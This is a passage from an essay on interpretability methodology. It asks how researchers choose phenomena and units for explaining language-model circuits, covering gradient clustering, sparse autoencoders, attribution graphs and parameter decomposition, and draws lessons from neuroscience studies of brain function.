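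Splitting in-context learning into two phenomena does well by this standard. Olsson and colleagues had defined both measures three years before Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads, so nobody invented the second phenomenon to save the claim about induction heads. That claim can still be refuted after the split, because induction heads should matter most for the token-loss difference in larger models too. The gap narrows in those models, which is evidence against the claim.

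For arithmetic, the heuristics correctly predicted which neurons each problem needs. They haven't yet predicted which problems the model will get wrong, and a new description of the behaviour would have to do that.

Researchers can legitimately restrict a circuit to the model's correct answers if they announce the restriction before the test, as Nikankin and colleagues did, but not if they add it only after the circuit has failed on errors. Even when they announce it in advance, the description is of limited use, because nobody can tell from a prompt alone whether the model will answer it correctly. The finding about objects could fix this. Zhang and colleagues changed the object information inside the circuit without changing the prompt. If the object causes the errors, replacing "bone" with "snack" in the prompt should often correct the intact model's answer, and anyone can check whether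 it does.

Sometimes the right response is to reject the phenomenon itself. Colaço (2018), in *Rip it up and start again*, studied memory transfer, the claim that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from material taken from a trained one. Sceptics attacked the evidence that such transfer occurred at all. The equivalent for a circuit would be to show that the model's right answers on the original prompts came from an accident of the templates, such as the right name always coming first, and that the supposed ability disappears when the templates change.

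## Can the network, rather than the researcher, supply the units of explanation?

Researchers who reject a phenomenon still have to find a better one, and their sense of which behaviours belong together may not match how a network's computation is divided. Several teams have therefore tried to derive units of computation from the network's activations, gradients or weights. If these model-native units exist and are stable, researchers could find out what a model does before they name it, and their choice of task would matter much less.

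### Clustering predictions by their gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to draw the units of explanation from the network itself in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, but some abilities appear suddenly. The researchers proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not, and that the loss curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps. To look for these skills, they needed to tell whether a model uses the same mechanism for two predictions without deciding beforehand what that mechanism is.

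They compared gradients. The gradient of the loss on one prediction gives, for every weight in the model, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If two predictions use the same weights, their gradients g and h should point in similar directions, which the cosine similarity measures:

similarity = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

In a model with three weights, the gradients (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have a similarity of 1, because both predictions depend on the first two weights in the same proportions. The gradient (0, 0, 5) has a similarity of 0 with either. Spectral clustering, a standard method, then groups the predictions by their pairwise similarities.

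The method takes a lot of compute, so Michaud and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 predictions from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Many of the 400 groups made sense. One contained predictions of various numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence. Most groups contained predictions of a single token, though usually for a recognizable reason. The method may partly produce this pattern, because gradients flow back from the predicted token, so two predictions of the same word will tend to have similar gradients in the last layers, whatever happened in earlier layers.

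The researchers did not name a task, but they still chose the data. They kept only predictions with a loss below 0.1, which means the model gave the right token a probability above about 90 per cent. They also removed cases that the model could solve by copying a repeated sequence, because these were common and clustered badly. This largely excluded induction, one of the best-known mechanisms in language models. They had no principled way to choose the number of groups. Clustering also puts each prediction in one group, as if it used only one skill, an assumption they call "likely unrealistic". Performance on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.

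They could check the method on a small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were on average more similar than gradients from different ones, so the method detects real divisions. But the group sizes didn't closely follow the subtasks' known frequencies.

### Sparse features without a task

A group of similar predictions is at most a phenomenon. To find mechanisms for such groups, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined this kind of clustering with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M. Each rewrites an activation x as

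x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

The directions v₁ to vₙ are the features, which make up the dictionary. The numbers f₁ to fₙ measure how strongly each feature is active, b is a constant, and ε is the remaining error. Training minimizes the size of ε plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so most features are inactive at any moment. The researchers set the strength of the penalty and the size of the dictionary, which here had 64 times as many features as x had dimensions.

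Marks and colleagues then treated features and errors as the nodes of a graph, estimated each node's effect from gradients and kept the nodes with the largest effects. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because some of those nodes are errors, and a single error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model.

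The circuits for two different grammatical constructions shared over 85 per cent of their features. One construction separates subject and verb with a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", and the other uses a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". A researcher who started from grammatical categories might have counted these as two mechanisms, although the model mostly uses the same one for both.

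For the unsupervised version, Marks and colleagues clustered predictions on ordinary text and searched for a circuit for each cluster, using the probability of the actual next token as the score. This gave thousands of circuits. The circuit for one cluster, in which the model predicted "to" before a verb, contained two mechanisms, although the cluster looked like one behaviour. One mechanism handles words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to", and the other handles objects, as in "They asked us to". A second cluster, of number sequences, also combined mechanisms. So automatic clustering can lump mechanisms together, just as a human label can.

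Clustering also leaves many decisions to the researcher. Marks and colleagues tried clustering by activations, by estimated effects and by weight gradients. They varied the confidence cut-off, again removed copying, and in most versions chose the number of clusters that maximized how many contained more than one example. They describe evaluating the results as an open problem.

### Do the features stay the same?

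If sparse features were the network's own units, a larger dictionary would add the missing ones without changing the others. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while others could replace features it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and many features split into several others. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Whether "Einstein" is one unit or a combination of several depends on the size of the dictionary.

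The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed used to train it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. For an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only around 30 per cent of them. Autoencoders with an older activity penalty, which Marks and colleagues used, were more stable than a newer design that fixes how many features can be active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

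Neither result shows that networks lack units of their own, since two dictionaries could describe the same computation with different directions, just as two circuits can use different redundant heads. But a researcher who trains one dictionary can't assume that the divisions between its features come from the network.

### Attribution graphs

Clusters average over many predictions, but in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic explain one output on one prompt, using an attribution graph of the features that led to it. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLP layers using sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When their largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely token matched the original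 model's on 50 per cent of test prompts.

To get closer to the model on a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention weights at their original values. The output on that prompt then matches exactly, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. Freezing also makes the direct effects between features additive. If s is an earlier feature with activation a and the connection from s to a later feature t has weight w, then

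contribution of s to t = a × w

A feature with activation 2, connected to t with weight 0.5, contributes 1 to t's input. That input is the sum of all such contributions, including those from errors, and t becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold. The team works back from the output to find which nodes matter and removes the rest.

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials. Three different features are active on "Digital", and the researchers grouped them by hand because only the word's initial D mattered on this prompt. On a prompt about electronics, the initial would be irrelevant, and they might have to separate the three features. What counts as one part here depends on the output to be explained, as Glennan's law leads us to expect.

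The researcher also chooses how much to prune. For another acronym, a strict threshold left 27 nodes and a looser one left 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features rather than errors or removed nodes, was 0.58 for the small graph and 0.87 for the large one.

The type of transcoder can change the mechanism that the graph depicts. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but left out a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other across layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph misrepresents the model if that loop exists in it.

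They therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. In a broader comparison, changes to the original and replacement models had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

On "36+59=", the graph of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. This broadly agrees with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found among neurons in other models. Both teams labelled the parts by hand, but one studied features and the other neurons, so their agreement is better evidence about how models add than either study alone.

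Freezing attention leaves a serious gap, because the graphs can't explain why the model attends to particular words. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a graph can show that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". Members of the same team added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

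A graph normally shows only active features, although an inactive feature can also matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To find these features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and they expect such pairs to be key to much future work. People have to choose these contrast prompts.

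### Clustering a prompt's possible answers

An attribution graph also needs a target output, and a model can continue most prompts in many ways. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) avoids picking one by sampling 500 continuations from Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions. It describes each continuation with two lists of numbers. One represents the continuation's meaning and is computed by a separate language model. The other gives the average effect of each transcoder feature in the prompt on the continuation's tokens.

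They then grouped the continuations to minimize

L = H + β[γD_meaning + (1 − γ)D_mechanism]

H is the entropy of the grouping, which rises with the number of groups and is highest when they are equal in size. Each D measures how far continuations lie from the centre of their group. A higher β favours tighter groups over fewer groups, and γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism.

Suppose all the continuations are in one group and splitting it into equal halves would reduce the term in square brackets by 0.8. The split would also raise H by ln 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.75, the reduction multiplied by β is 0.6, which is less than the increase in H, so the group stays whole. At β = 1 the product is 0.8, so the same continuations split into two groups.

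When the researchers asked who sang "If god was one of us", the answers fell into three groups at β = 0.5, five at 0.75 and nine at 1. The three groups at β = 0.5 followed the style of the answer rather than the singer. One group named solo artists and put the song title in bold, another named bands and gave extra detail, and the third used plainer sentences. Sorting the answers by singer would have missed this division. However, the mechanism scores average over every token in the answer, including tokens that only carry formatting, which may favour grouping by style.

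The groups have some causal support. Cho and colleagues took the most influential features from a typical continuation in each group and turned them up or down. The strength of the change correlated with the effect on the logits of that group's continuations, with coefficients of 0.21 to 0.39. The correlation was near zero or slightly negative when they formed groups by meaning alone, and 0.12 to 0.23 when they used features from a randomly chosen member of the original groups. The joint method therefore finds something that grouping by meaning misses, but the effects are modest. Although nobody chose a target answer, the results still depend on the choice of question, embedding model, transcoder and the two settings.

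### Taking the weights apart

Sparse features describe activations, and transcoders approximate the layers that produce them. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq led the first versions in 2025. These worked mostly on toy models, where they could recover mechanisms the researchers already knew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is still tiny by commercial standards.

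They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes one direction to its output, u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later variant, builds on this interpretation. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and a correction term accounts for any difference from the original weights.

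A second network learns to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A piece has to stay if g is 1, but if g is 0, researchers should be able to remove it completely or partly, alone or with any other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as important. To enforce the removal requirement, training includes random combinations of removals and a search for the most damaging ones.

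Training penalizes high importance, so it rewards explaining each output with few pieces. This isn't enough to separate mechanisms, since one piece could do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty on how often a piece is important. If a piece has importance 1 at N tokens in a batch and 0 elsewhere, this penalty is proportional to

N log₂(1 + N)

A piece used at 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of about 9,970. Two pieces, each used at a different 500 tokens, incur a total penalty of about 8,970, so the objective favours the split, although the first penalty would be the same either way. "Simple" here means narrow in form and seldom needed, which is one reasonable meaning among several. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that this choice is the best. They also saw signs that some pieces still did two unrelated jobs.

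Parameter decomposition could remove some of the ambiguity that redundant heads create. If two such heads are in the same layer, one piece of the decomposition can span both, and researchers don't have to decide which head belongs to the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues found that pieces of attention layers typically span several heads, so the head, the usual unit of circuit research, may not match how the network divides its computation. If the redundant heads are in different layers, however, marking either one as important could satisfy the objective.

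The decomposition produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces active. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces active | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
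| All pieces, without the correction term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces together nearly reproduce the model, but the important ones alone leave out much of what it learned in later training. The decomposition also falls far short of the requirement that any of the unimportant pieces can be removed. When a search looked for harmful combinations of removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but accept that the decomposition isn't robust to the longer search.

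They report less feature splitting than with transcoders. Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, and reducing it would answer part of the objection from Leask and colleagues. Researchers still choose the number of pieces, the weight of each penalty and the training text. Bushnaq and colleagues call well-behaved pieces strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but note that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

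### Does a unit explain anything by itself?

The best argument for model-native units is that human labels often divide behaviour in the wrong places, and there is good evidence that they do. Pythia-70M handles two grammatical constructions with mostly the same features, and it predicts the word "to" in two different ways. Copy suppression also operates much more broadly than in finding indirect objects. Researchers who looked only for circuits for tasks they had already named could miss all of this. But the argument doesn't show that the network supplies one correct set of units to replace our labels, and the fact that the units change with dictionary size and seed counts against that idea.

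The usual reply is that a unit explains nothing until someone says what it is supposed to explain. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by using either profession or gender. On a balanced set, its answers matched profession 61.9 per cent of the time and gender 87.4 per cent. A person inspected the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that responds to female-related words. Removing those 55 raised the match with profession to 88.5 per cent and lowered the match with gender to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. If the aim had been to explain how the classifier detects gender, many of the removed features would have been the mechanism.

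Parameter decomposition uses no task labels, but its training still depends on a chosen phenomenon, the model's predictions on text from the Pile. Whether and how often a piece is important depends on that text, so training on computer code alone could give different pieces. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) makes this choice explicit by decomposing only what the model uses on data that researchers select, which also takes much less computation. Even with the full decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues had to pick behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing gendered pronouns, before they could trace circuits.

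The reply is right about explanation, since a list of 10,000 pieces doesn't explain why a model closed a bracket. But this doesn't show that the pieces are products of our questions. Whatever researchers want to explain, they can check whether a feature responds to female-related words and what changes when they remove it. The same feature can also help explain behaviours that nobody had in mind when they trained the dictionary.

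Using the units to edit a model is a fairer test than asking whether they look sensible. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used their units to edit by hand how a small model predicts emotions. They had found the units without singling out emotion, so a successful edit is some evidence that the units are useful beyond the objective that produced them. A stronger test would be to make the same edit with a circuit found specifically for emotion words, then compare how much each edit disturbs the model's other predictions.

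## What can neuroscience teach about assigning functions to parts?

Whichever units researchers choose, they usually learn what a unit does by disabling it and watching what changes. Neuroscientists have similarly long studied what people and animals can no longer do after damage to one area of the brain. They can seldom check their conclusions, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which engineers already understood.

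### Is there a transistor for Donkey Kong?

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a processor that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other people had photographed the chip through a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up its circuits. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then started each game and recorded whether the processor drew the first frame.

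Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Doing the same to any one of another 200 stopped two games, and to any one of another 186, only one. Disabling any one of the rest, about 45 per cent of the transistors, made no difference.

A neuroscientist who found that an animal needed a neuron for one behaviour but not for two others might call it the neuron for that behaviour. By the same reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because transistors form simple parts, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose a transistor helps the processor carry a digit when a sum exceeds 255, and Donkey Kong is the only game tested that needs such a sum to start. Disabling the transistor would stop none of the other games tested, but it would stop an untested payroll program that needs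 such sums.

The 186 transistors would score perfectly on a test of specificity, since removing any one of them breaks one game and leaves the other two unaffected. Adding a fourth game could shorten the list. The experiment also covered only the start of each game, so it would miss a transistor that matters only later.

Methods that only observe the chip did no better. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed were not directly related to it. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Both signals are important to the processor's operation, but finding them doesn't explain how it carries out an instruction.

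The example exaggerates the case against specialized parts. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which the processor reads from memory outside the chip, so no engineer designed a transistor for either game. A neural network, by contrast, stores what it has learned in the same weights that do the computing, and some of those weights could serve a single task. The components for addition that Li and Subramani found come fairly close to doing so.

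Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the processor repeat one operation, such as a single sum. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for adders. Interpretability researchers can write short prompts that require little besides the operation they want to study, but they have to guess the operation first.

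### Is it the same behaviour in every laboratory?

Experiments on a part's function also depend on how researchers produce the behaviour. Neuroscientists set this out in step-by-step instructions called a protocol. Sullivan (2008) explains in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols* that a protocol for an experiment on learning specifies what the animal will experience, what the experimenter will measure and how large a change counts as learning. Laboratories often differ on these details for idiosyncratic reasons, yet report their results under the same name. Circuit researchers make similar decisions when they choose prompts, a score and a threshold.

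One of Sullivan's cases is social recognition memory in mice. In 2000, Kogan and colleagues put a young mouse into an adult's cage for two minutes, then returned it 24 hours later. An adult that remembers the young mouse spends less time sniffing and following it the second time. Seven adults with unusually low levels of CREB, a protein that helps neurons switch genes on, investigated the young mouse as much as they had the day before. The philosopher John Bickle argued that experiments like this explain behaviour directly in molecular terms. Sullivan replies that the result can explain the behaviour observed in that laboratory, but not what another laboratory observed with a different protocol, or social memory in general.

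Another result from Kogan and colleagues supports her. Mice that had lived alone for even a day still recognized the young mouse after 30 minutes, but not after 24 hours. Earlier researchers had kept their animals alone and had seen only short-lived memory, so the way they housed the animals had determined which kind of memory they could study.

But different protocols don't always produce different phenomena. For example, very different instruments can detect the same melting point of lead. Researchers need experiments to determine whether two protocols concern the same thing, and those who study circuits can easily begin by testing whether a circuit transfers from one team's prompts to another's.

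*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before they look for the circuit behind it. Disabling a part of the brain may show that an animal needs it for a behaviour, but not what the animal is doing. For example, people with Parkinson's disease move slowly, which seems to come from a reluctance to exert effort rather than a need to slow down to stay accurate. When experimenters asked patients to make reaching movements at set speeds, the patients were as accurate as healthy people but needed more attempts to achieve those speeds. An explanation of the slowness therefore has to include whatever sets the effort a person is willing to make, which a search for the source of inaccuracy would miss.

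*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) also treats the computation as the thing to be explained. In what van Bree calls the premechanism stage, researchers link a computation to places and times in the brain. In the mechanism stage, they show how organized interactions between parts produce that computation. A list of the attention heads that affect a score belongs to the premechanism stage. Wang and colleagues went further when they worked out what information the S-inhibition heads pass to the name mover heads.

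### How much can a simple task reveal?

Scientists prefer simple tasks because they are easier to analyse, but a simple task limits what any recording can show. Gao, Ganguli and colleagues worked out a form of this limit in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017). They measured the complexity of brain activity by its dimensionality, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. If a task varies in K ways, such as direction and time, the dimensionality can't exceed about

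C × (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂) × … × (L_K/λ_K)

Each L is the range over which the task varies in one respect, each λ is how far it has to vary in that respect before the activity changes substantially, and C is a constant of around 1. Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction, a range of 360 degrees, and the activity changes substantially every 90 degrees. If each reach takes 600 milliseconds and the activity changes substantially every 150 milliseconds, the limit is about 4 × 4 = 16 dimensions. Recording from a million neurons instead of a hundred can't raise this limit. A scientist who finds 15 dimensions therefore can't tell whether the brain is simple, because the task was too simple to produce many more.

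The formula assumes activity that varies smoothly with the task, so it doesn't carry over directly to a set of prompts, but the general point does. For example, on indirect-object prompts, head 10.7 seemed only to work against the right name, and researchers had to study it on ordinary web pages to recognize that it was doing copy suppression. Jonas and Kording suspected the same problem with their six patterns, because three games that were just starting up would use only a small part of what the processor can do.

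### Inferring the process from the activity

Brain scans show where activity rises while a person performs a task. Scientists often also infer the mental process from the activity. For example, if an area that was active in earlier studies of language is active again, they conclude that the person is using language. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference and points out that it is not logically valid, because other processes may activate the same area.

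The inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack estimated how much. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in part of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that scientists associate with language. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of these two rates, known as the Bayes factor:

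(166 / 869) / (199 / 2,353) ≈ 0.191 / 0.085 ≈ 2.3

If someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a task involved language, seeing the area active should raise that estimate to 69 per cent. An estimate of 10 per cent should rise only to about 20. Both changes imply a Bayes factor below 3, which is weak evidence by convention. Smaller regions were more informative, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Similarly, neurons in language models turned out to be more specific to a task than whole MLP blocks.

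Interpretability researchers make a reverse inference when they see an active feature and conclude that the model is doing what the feature's label describes. They can estimate the strength of this inference better than Poldrack could, because they can run the model on as much text as they like and count how often the feature is active. But they still have to decide which texts involve the process. Poldrack had the same difficulty, because the database he used had coarse categories, such as "memory" and "attention", that probably don't match how the mind is organized.

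Many neuroscientists now use decoding, which trains a classifier to identify a mental process from a pattern of activity rather than from one active area. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) grants that the methods are impressive but advises caution about using them for reverse inference. A classifier can succeed by using information that the system ignores, as in the extreme case of the probes that worked on a randomized copy of BERT.

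### Reused areas

Like Broca's area, other regions of the cortex are active during many kinds of task. Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in *Neural reuse* (2010) and found that a typical region was active during tasks from nine of eleven domains, such as vision, language and reasoning. He argued that evolution and learning give existing circuits new uses while keeping the old ones. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, traces the opposite idea, that each mental ability has its own place in the brain, back to phrenology. He considers two alternatives. Scientists could accept that each ability may involve several areas and each area several abilities, or they could redefine the abilities and the brain structures until they match better.

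Anderson hoped that a brain region might perform one fairly abstract operation that many tasks use, so scientists should separate what a region does from what it is used for. Studies of transformer components that recur across tasks rely on the same distinction.

Other philosophers doubt that every region has a single operation. Burnston, in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, asks whether familiar categories such as memory and attention correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain. He had argued in 2016 that an area's function can depend on context. One of his examples was MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long regarded as the motion area. Many of its neurons also respond to depth, and stimulating them can change an animal's judgement of how far away something is. Describing MT as processing "motion or depth" leaves open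 which of the two it contributes to on a given occasion.

To choose between these views, scientists have to test whether a description of a part predicts what it does in contexts they didn't use to form the description. Anderson's approach works for that part if one abstract description predicts its behavior in new contexts, while Burnston's fits better if scientists have to keep adding conditions. Copy suppression accounts for much, but not all, of what head 10.7 does on new text, which gives some support to both views.

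### Many outputs from one circuit, and one output from many

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 26 neurons that controls a crab's stomach muscles, is among the best-understood circuits in biology. It produces a fast rhythm that filters food and a slower one that moves the teeth inside the stomach. Biologists know most of its wiring, but the wiring alone doesn't determine what the circuit does. Chemicals called neuromodulators change how excitable the neurons are and how strongly they affect each other, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. So whether such a neuron belongs to the chewing circuit depends on the animal's state as well as the neuron's connections.

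Very different circuits can also produce the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified filtering circuit with three model cells, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. About 2 per cent of the versions, or some 450,000, produced a realistic rhythm, and their settings varied widely. The average of those settings may not produce the rhythm, so a biologist who averaged measurements from many crabs could describe a circuit that no crab has.

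Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures perform the same function, as distinct from redundancy, in which identical copies do. The simulations concern differences between individuals, so their closest equivalent in machine learning is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. Degeneracy can also occur within a single ganglion. Saideman, Blitz and Nusbaum (2007), in *Convergent Motor Patterns from Divergent Circuits*, produced similar chewing rhythms in two ways, by stimulating an input neuron and by applying a peptide. The two rhythms came from different circuits, although the same neurons and connections were available in both cases.

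The crab experiments support the idea that a network may have different circuits for the same task, so finding more than one doesn't necessarily mean the search failed. But Saideman and colleagues observed each circuit working in the ganglion, whereas Chen and colleagues tested their two indirect-object circuits with the rest of GPT-2 small switched off.

Degenerate circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions may differ under stress. Crabs' filtering rhythms stay regular over a wide range of temperatures, but when the water becomes too warm, they break down differently from one crab to another. To test whether two language models solve a task the same way, researchers could likewise compare how the models fail on unusual prompts or under increasing noise.

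### The loop between abilities and mechanisms

Neuroscientists often look at the brain to decide whether two tasks measure the same ability. In the stop signal task, a person presses a key when they see a face, unless they get a signal not to. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. Psychologists use both to measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, but the Simon task may also involve choosing between responses. If both tasks used the same neural mechanism, they would seem to measure the same ability.

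*Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) argues that researchers have to make two decisions before they can say that two mechanisms are the same. No two mechanisms match in every detail, so researchers have to decide which differences matter. They also have to decide which parts belong to each mechanism and which are only background conditions. Both decisions depend on which ability they want to explain, and they study that ability through tasks, so the reasoning is circular. Francken and colleagues call this loop the "cycle of kinds".

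Circuit researchers face the same loop. They can compare circuits to find out whether active and passive sentences pose the same task for a model. But the answer can depend on whether they compare components or signals, as it did in mGPT, and on the contrast prompt, which they choose based on what they think the task is.

Francken and colleagues don't consider the loop vicious, because researchers can revise their tasks as they go. They can start with a rough task, find some of the parts, use these to design a better task, and look again. Something like this happened with in-context learning, when evidence about attention heads led researchers to focus on a difference between two measures of behaviour. Francken and colleagues conclude that scientists can't reform their categories from evidence about the brain alone, and must also attend to behaviour. That is also a problem for anyone who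 expects to settle which tasks are the same by looking at model-native units.

Two teams that start with different tasks could each revise them until tasks and circuits fit together, and still end up with different classifications. Francken and colleagues accept several classifications for different purposes, as long as each is consistent with the causal facts. If the two teams have the same purpose, they can at least compare how well their classifications predict the effects of new interventions.

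### Networks trained on many tasks

Neuroscientists can test these ideas in small artificial networks, where they can observe every unit and connection. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another over time, on 20 tasks like those used in experiments with monkeys. They found clusters of units that served groups of related tasks, and disabling a cluster impaired only the tasks that shared a particular computation. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used 15 such tasks to investigate why.

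Their networks' activity changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + Vu + b)

Here h is the list of all the units' activities, and u is the input, which includes a signal for the current task. W and V are learned weights, b is a constant, σ is a nonlinear function and τ sets how fast the activity changes. The researchers also added noise during training. A fixed point is a value of h at which dh/dt = 0, so activity that reaches it stays there. Activity flows towards stable fixed points and away from unstable ones, so a map of these points shows how the network computes.

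In one task, the network receives a direction, waits, and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. During the wait, both tasks use the same ring of fixed points, and the network stores a direction by keeping its activity near one place on the ring. The task signal changes where the activity goes when the network receives the direction. After that, the network only has to hold the response direction and produce the response. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern of activity a dynamical motif.

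To test whether two tasks share a motif, the researchers gradually changed the input from one task's signal to the other's, u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂, with α going from 0 to 1, and tracked the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the points moved smoothly. Some pairs of tasks failed the test because a relevant fixed point jumped. This doesn't prove that those tasks use separate motifs, since the points might have moved smoothly along a different path between the two signals.

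The motifs correspond to stages of a task, such as holding a direction in memory, rather than to whole tasks. They also explain why damage impairs particular tasks, which Jonas and Kording's counts could not. Disabling one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the ring normally rotated at response time into a position where the output units could read it, but without the cluster it hardly rotated.

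Shared motifs appeared in every type of network they tried, including large ones with no noise, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. Each motif tended to have its own cluster of units when units could take only positive values, but the motifs were spread across units when values could also be negative. Yang and colleagues' method of looking at one unit at a time would have missed the spread-out motifs.

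In a further test, Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that together contained every motif a third task needed. They then froze the network and trained only the new task's signal. The network learned the third task about as quickly as one that had practised all 14 others. Networks that lacked one of the motifs learned more slowly and less reliably. This is strong evidence that the motifs are working parts, because the researchers had identified them before the network used them for the new task.

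The researchers' choices still influenced the motifs. They had to pick a threshold for separating clusters of units, and in two cases they disabled a pair of neighbouring clusters together. More importantly, the 15 tasks share subtasks by design, and Driscoll and colleagues suspect this is why the networks developed modular parts. Here the choice of tasks affected the network itself as well as the analysis. A language model learns from text that circuit researchers usually didn't select, and its computation may not divide into parts as neatly.

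Brains may reuse parts in a similar way. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) describes an experiment in which two monkeys switched between three related tasks. The tasks shared patterns of brain activity that represented what the monkeys saw and how they should respond.

### Where the comparison breaks down

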